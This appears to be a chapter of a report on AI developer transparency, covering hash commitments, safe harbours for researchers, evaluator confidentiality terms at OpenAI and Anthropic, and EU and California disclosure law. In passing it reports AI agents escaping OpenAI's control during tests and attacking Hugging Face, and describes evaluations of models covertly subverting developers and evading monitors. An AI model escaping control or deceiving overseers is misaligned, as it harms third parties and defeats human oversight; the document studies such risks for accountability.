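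Judged by the three questions, though, the worry that disclosure will make rivals hurry is a weak reason for secrecy. Disclosure would increase haste in general rather than enable a particular harmful act, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in keeping rivals ignorant. If it is about to sell the model, the product will reveal most of what the figures would. The argument is stronger for models that stay inside the company, but there it supports giving the figures privately to a regulator, not withholding them from everyone. Rivals who have no figures may also overestimate the company's lead and hurry for no reason.

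### Delays, summaries and chosen recipients

A good safety reason often justifies withholding only some details, only from some readers, or only for a limited time. A delay suits information that becomes safer to release with time, such as details of a flaw that maintainers are fixing. It should end on a set date or at an event that outsiders can recognise, because otherwise it may become permanent. In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. Anthropic promised to release details of the flaws it had listed no later than 135 days after it reported each one. It also said in its launch announcement that it would reveal specifics after a fix was in place. These promises conflict if a maintainer takes longer than 135 days to fix a flaw.

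Summaries work when readers need the conclusion more than the details. For example, a company could show how fast its internal use of AI was growing by setting its computing power in January at 100 and reporting later months relative to that, without saying how many chips it had.

By choosing who receives a dangerous model, a developer can let defenders use it before attackers do. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and security companies. Anthropic also gave it to some open-source developers, and widened access to the model's successor in August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). But defenders who aren't chosen have to wait. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board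 choose the recipients, so that testers don't have to fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

### Publishing a hash first

A developer can also keep a document private and prove later that it had the document on a certain date. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. When the developer eventually releases the document, anyone can run the same procedure and check that the result matches the published string. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different string, and no existing computer could find a second document that produces the same string.

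For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues published more than a dozen SHA-3 hashes of reports and attack programs, and promised to replace each hash with a link to the document. The reports and programs covered browsers, operating systems and cryptographic software, among other things.

Until Anthropic releases the files behind such a hash, readers know only that it has committed itself to something. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files could have been empty. A dozen documents also can't confirm a claim about thousands of flaws, and Anthropic could have published a hash for every report it had written with little extra effort. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a flaw it is slow to report stays secret for longer.

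A hash may not conceal a short document. If a company hashes only a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then revealing the string later with the score. It should also say in advance which hashed documents it will reveal. Otherwise it could hash ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

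Developers could use hashes for more than software flaws. A company could publish a hash of its danger threshold before testing a model, and readers could later confirm that it hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the results. The makers of a secret benchmark could publish a hash of their questions, then release the questions when they retire the test to show that every model had faced the same ones.

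## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish

If a developer has hashed a document but not released it, readers can learn what it contains only from an outsider who has read it. The developer chooses that outsider, decides what to show them, and usually has some say over what they publish. Researchers who test only the public product can work without an invitation, but the developer can close the accounts they need.

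### Researchers with an ordinary account

To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, but the terms of service usually forbid asking. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers and described how, under these rules, people trying to make the models safer can lose their accounts without being given a reason, or even be sued.

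Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often at Midjourney. One artist found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees. They can also have trouble opening a new account because companies block their credit cards and e-mail addresses.

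Some researchers respond by choosing milder tests, delaying publication or telling only close contacts what they have found. Many study Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without risking suspension. The evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had decided to do such research anyway, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. It shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have also told some researchers to redact parts of their findings.

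Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. As legal protection, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As technical protection, it would promise to try not to penalise their accounts and to restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

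Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and that it would not cover crimes. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's filters can't distinguish a researcher's request for bomb instructions from anyone else's. Longpre and colleagues suggest either letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers, who would use traceable accounts, or creating a transparent appeals process. They also want someone other than the company to judge good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves.

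In response to a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered only security research, to academic research on model safety, but the limits of the protection remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea of a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

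Companies can now adopt a standard safe-harbour text instead of writing their own. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, has published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that also covers unintended behaviour by AI systems. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service, promises not to sue, and agrees to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. This covers the legal half of the 2024 proposal fairly well. But the statement doesn't require companies to restore suspended accounts or offer appeals, and most researchers are more likely to have an account suspended than to be sued.

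OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability not to disclose it until the company gives notice, though it says it only wants to coordinate timing.

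In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found no evidence that Anthropic had an appeals process. The company now publishes figures on appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The figures cover every kind of user, so they don't show how many researchers lost access or how long they waited to get it back.

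*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that, even without a law, developers could grant most of this protection by contract, including a promise not to retaliate against people who report vulnerabilities.

### What a confidentiality agreement controls

Researchers can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks METR's reports on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models as having had "no company involvement." To test a closed model thoroughly, METR needs an agreement with the developer. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided three things that ordinary customers don't get: a version of the model without the usual guardrails, the model's full chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

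Such agreements differ in six terms that affect how far a reader can trust the resulting report.

The scope defines which models, records and period the evaluator can examine. A narrow scope limits what readers can conclude from a report, even if the report is accurate. If evaluators examine one training run and find no problems, readers have learned very little about the other runs. A developer that sets the scope can also exclude the areas where it knows it has problems.

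Some developers also choose which staff an evaluator may talk to. In its current pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. OpenAI has a legitimate worry that an engineer who talks freely could reveal secrets unrelated to safety. But the rule also means that an engineer can't discuss a complaint with Apollo without the company finding out, and readers can't tell how many engineers this deters.

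A developer has the most control when evaluators need its approval for the text of their report. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. A company can influence a report this way without rejecting a sentence, because evaluators who know they need its consent may soften their criticism in advance. A right to comment is much less of a problem, because evaluators can correct the mistakes a developer points out and ignore its other comments.

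Redaction lets the developer remove particular passages. A contract seen by Reuters bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk. For example, an evaluator might conclude from a description of how a monitoring system works that it misses certain kinds of misbehaviour. If the developer removes the description and leaves the conclusion, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it, though that is still better than relying on the developer's.

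Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI attests to it, meaning it formally confirms that the information is true, or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule prevents a junior engineer's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. But it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that only staff can supply, such as whether the company left out a test that went badly. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

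Meta-transparency, an evaluator's right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see or publish, reduces the damage that the other terms can do. For example, suppose that evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 assessments and miss none, and that developers have half of those findings removed.

| What evaluators can say about redactions | Reports that mention no problem and no redaction | Of these, how many conceal a problem |
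|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 15 (18%) |
| That the company removed a serious finding | 70 | None |

A bare notice that the company has redacted something is less useful. If companies also remove harmless trade secrets from 20 of the 70 good reports, 35 reports will carry a notice, and 15 of those (43%) will conceal a serious problem. Readers can trust the 50 reports without a notice, but they can't tell which of the 35 with one conceal a serious problem.

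OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo's agreement also lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

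### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI on two projects in the summer of 2026. They worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which led to the report they published on the same day as OpenAI's. They also worked on a trial of embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside a developer with access to its systems, records or staff.

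OpenAI planned to let the investigators in for two days. They stayed for six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but if the investigators had left on schedule or noticed fewer gaps, they would have based their report on a less complete record. Even six days was short for a team of three, two from METR and one from Redwood. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

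OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received.

They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. A contract guaranteeing evaluators editorial control would therefore not fully solve the problem, because they would still have to think about their next invitation. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so money can't explain the caution. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or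 implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The trial ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future evaluations. They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards.

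| | Hugging Face investigation | July–August trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, after a plan for two | Three weeks |
| What evaluators saw | Transcripts of the agents' work, more complete by the last visit | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff |
| What the public received | A detailed report with redactions | A broad summary |
| What evaluators could say about the editing | That OpenAI had redacted non-public information, and which kinds of changes they had made | Nothing about the redactions independently of OpenAI |

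The trial gave the evaluators deeper access to OpenAI's systems but gave the public much less information. OpenAI had a good safety reason for keeping some information private, because the trial concerned weaknesses in its security and a full report could have helped attackers. That reason justifies removing technical details, but not preventing the evaluators from saying that OpenAI had removed something, since an attacker can't use that fact.

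### The September pledges and the October negotiations

On 12 September, between the end of the trial and the publication of its summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

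Evaluators then told the companies what they thought these promises should mean. On 18 September, they and other researchers published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. The developer must not own them, give them other significant business or make their pay depend on what they find.
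2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and terms, publish their evidence, and speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security or privacy.
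4. The company must not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
5. For the purposes of the evaluation, they should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics. The signatories want developers to adopt standard terms and suggest AEF-1, an existing standard, as a model. Readers could then look for departures from the standard instead of reconstructing each contract from press reports.

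Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, one person said.

The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But staff may be less candid if a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare its practices with a competitor's.

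Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. That is hard to reconcile with METR's June note, unless OpenAI had changed its policy or meant only embedded evaluations.

Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new ones, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other, which confirmed that it wanted control over some reports. Its caution about unfamiliar evaluators is understandable, but it means they gain independence only after writing reports that Anthropic approves of.

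Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. When Anthropic announced this in September, it said it had not yet settled what evaluators could see and how they would report. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, said evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Reuters did not say whether Anthropic would treat Faculty as a new evaluator and require approval of its reports. Faculty's independence is also in question, because Accenture announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude, and it is difficult to see how this arrangement meets the letter's first condition.

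### Three dismissals

Employees who work with outside evaluators also take a risk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety or alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI accused them of passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

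OpenAI did not name the organisation. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

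Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not say what the breach was. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion isn't evidence, and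 neither side has published enough for anyone else to decide. OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company that lets evaluators see confidential material needs its staff to follow rules about sharing it.

Whatever the truth of the case, Wang's worry about its effect seems justified. She wrote that her former colleagues would learn from it that they could be fired without explanation for working closely with outside safety groups. Employees who believe this will tell evaluators less, even those OpenAI has authorised them to speak to. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That fear proved at least partly wrong, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks after he voiced it.

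### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. It said these would also help it meet its commitments under September's White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All four can publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, but their tasks and access differ a lot.

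| | Task | Main access | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, authorised staff | Two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably test its monitors again | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings on alignment and monitoring |
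| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance | Findings on the tests |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them public |

This is far more than an ordinary customer gets, and more than most outside evaluators got in 2024. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked four good organisations, and he welcomed the agreements because the company had signed them voluntarily. But he concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access.

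Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who has to request each document must first know that it exists. Employees often learn about problems from a colleague's message, long before anyone writes a report. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

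OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims. This would be a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised something else. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

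Goodfire's role fits the letter's conditions least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that helps debug a model is poorly placed to assure the public that the model is sound, though the work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

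### One part of one model's training

Apollo's agreement is the most fully documented of the four, partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain its terms. It planned to send six people for four months to examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
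- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The agreement restricts Apollo to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. It also said a truly independent evaluation would need employee-level access, including all relevant data, logs and documents, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

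By December, Apollo sounded less satisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article doesn't say where or in what context he said this, so it is unclear whether OpenAI narrowed the scope after signing or the two sides understood it differently from the start. Transluce likewise said its own pilot did not offer employee-level access.

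OpenAI said the pilot would give Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, as well as staff support and computing resources. That list doesn't address Meinke's objection to how little of the training the material covered.

Researchers at Nightingale said these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The limits make it harder to confirm OpenAI's claims than to refute them. If Apollo finds a single place where training rewarded subversion, the first claim is false, however little of the process Apollo saw. But if Apollo sees only one of ten equally suspicious parts, it has a 90% chance of missing a problem confined to one of them. If it found nothing, OpenAI could not fairly cite the report as evidence that its training was sound. Apollo is at least free to explain this in its reports, whereas METR and Redwood could not have explained the redactions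 in their summer trial.

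## What the law makes developers disclose

OpenAI signed its contracts with Apollo and METR voluntarily, but it must disclose what the law requires. It still writes most of the required documents itself. The main disclosure duties for developers of leading models come from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. American securities law adds others for companies that sell shares to the public.

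| Recipient | What the developer owes | Law | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content | AI Act | Yes |
| The public | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | SB 53 | Yes, with redactions |
| Regulators | Technical documentation, on request | AI Act | No |
| Regulators | Incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use | SB 53 | Only an anonymised yearly report on incidents |
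| Firms building on a model | Its capabilities, limits and technical details | AI Act | Only if the developer chooses to publish it |
| Investors | Finances, major contracts and material risks | Securities law | Yes |

### Training data summaries in the EU

The AI Act's disclosure rules cover "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the central rule, requires developers of such models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained the models on. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by then.

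The template asks for the amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the top range is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they also used licensed, personal or AI-generated material. Large companies also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken. A company that scraped a million domains would list 100,000 of them, and a small blog would probably not be included even if the company had copied every post.

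Some developers have managed this without much trouble. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported review of five summaries. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM and the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The reviewers found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, though some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

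The pass rate means little because several of these developers were already unusually open about their data. The missing summaries matter more. OpenAI and Google both released new flagship models after August 2025, so they can't rely on the extra time allowed for older models. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the one-year gap between when the duty began and when the Commission could enforce it.

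Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 53. The Mozilla-backed review came out five months before the Commission gained this power, so it can't show whether the threat of fines changed developers' behaviour.

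### Frameworks and transparency reports in California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) notes. It focuses on catastrophic risk and does not address training data, which California covers in AB 2013. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI rules, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

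The law covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company recognises dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

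The company still decides what to promise. Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause development in February 2026 because SB 53 doesn't require such a pledge. When a company materially changes its framework, the law requires only that it publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A small developer need only include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card satisfies the law if it contains the required information. Google's three-week delay in publishing its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model was above the threshold.

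The compute threshold may exclude more models than readers expect. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below it. If Anthropic counted compute as the law does, it didn't have to publish transparency reports for those models, and it published their system cards voluntarily.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. This gives readers roughly the notice that METR and Redwood could not give about their summer trial at OpenAI. But no outsider has to approve a redaction, so unless the state decides to check, a company could remove an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

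SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers that violate the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. A company with $30 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $900 million.

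### What European regulators can ask for

The documentation that EU developers keep for regulators is far more detailed than the public summary. Article 53 requires them to record how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give this record to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The minimum contents depend on the model's size and risk, and include its architecture, number of parameters and the origin of its data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, also lists the computing used, the training time and the energy consumption. Together, these items cover most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

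The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, combines these requirements into a single form. The form shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while those firms get only a range. Developers who sign the Code also agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years.

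OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties still apply to xAI and Meta, but the two companies must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold documents from the AI Office, because the Act expressly protects them. Article 78 requires officials to protect confidential business information and source code, to request only what they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. As a result, when the Office says nothing about a developer, the public can't tell whether it found the developer's documents satisfactory or never asked for them.

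Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. They must still publish the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-R1 would be below that threshold, since training its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify as open source under the exemption, because it restricts who may use the models.

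Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### Incident reports under SB 53

California gives developers 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The law recognises four kinds:

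- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

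OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack caused no known injuries or damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth category seems a plausible fit, and a company's lawyers could argue that the agents had deceived nobody at OpenAI or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it didn't have to report one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. OpenAI did announce the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

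The 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident. In that respect the law is easier on developers with poor monitoring, who might discover an incident late or never.

Even incidents reported to the state stay mostly secret. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027. This protects security details, but it also prevents readers from learning which companies have the same problem repeatedly.

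Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they choose "another reasonable schedule". Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. It also exempts universities doing research.

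### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He accuses the company of disclosing too little, but does not bring a separate claim under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance.

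The first claim in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI obstructed his investigation. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He wants details of every incident OpenAI knows about.

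OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. He added that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The investigation has already produced a count of cases in which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. But the public had heard about only a handful of them. A subpoena can be a better source than a routine filing because an investigator can ask about things no form covers and go to court if the answer is incomplete.

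### Firms that build on a model

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give information about their models to companies that use them in products, such as a program that sorts job applications. The information must be enough for these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with their own duties under the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, it must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date and architecture, and the type and origin of its training data.

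Developers can protect trade secrets more easily in disclosures to customers than in those to the AI Office, because a competitor could sign up as a customer. This is why the Code's form gives customers a range for the number of parameters instead of a figure. If the top range is "more than a trillion", customers learn little about the largest models. Most customers probably care more about how often a model makes mistakes in their own work, such as misreading a CV, than about its size.

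SB 53 contains no equivalent, so a Californian business building on a frontier model gets only the public transparency report and any further information it can negotiate from the developer.

### Auditors

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, then sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Large developers now have to report how far they involved outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

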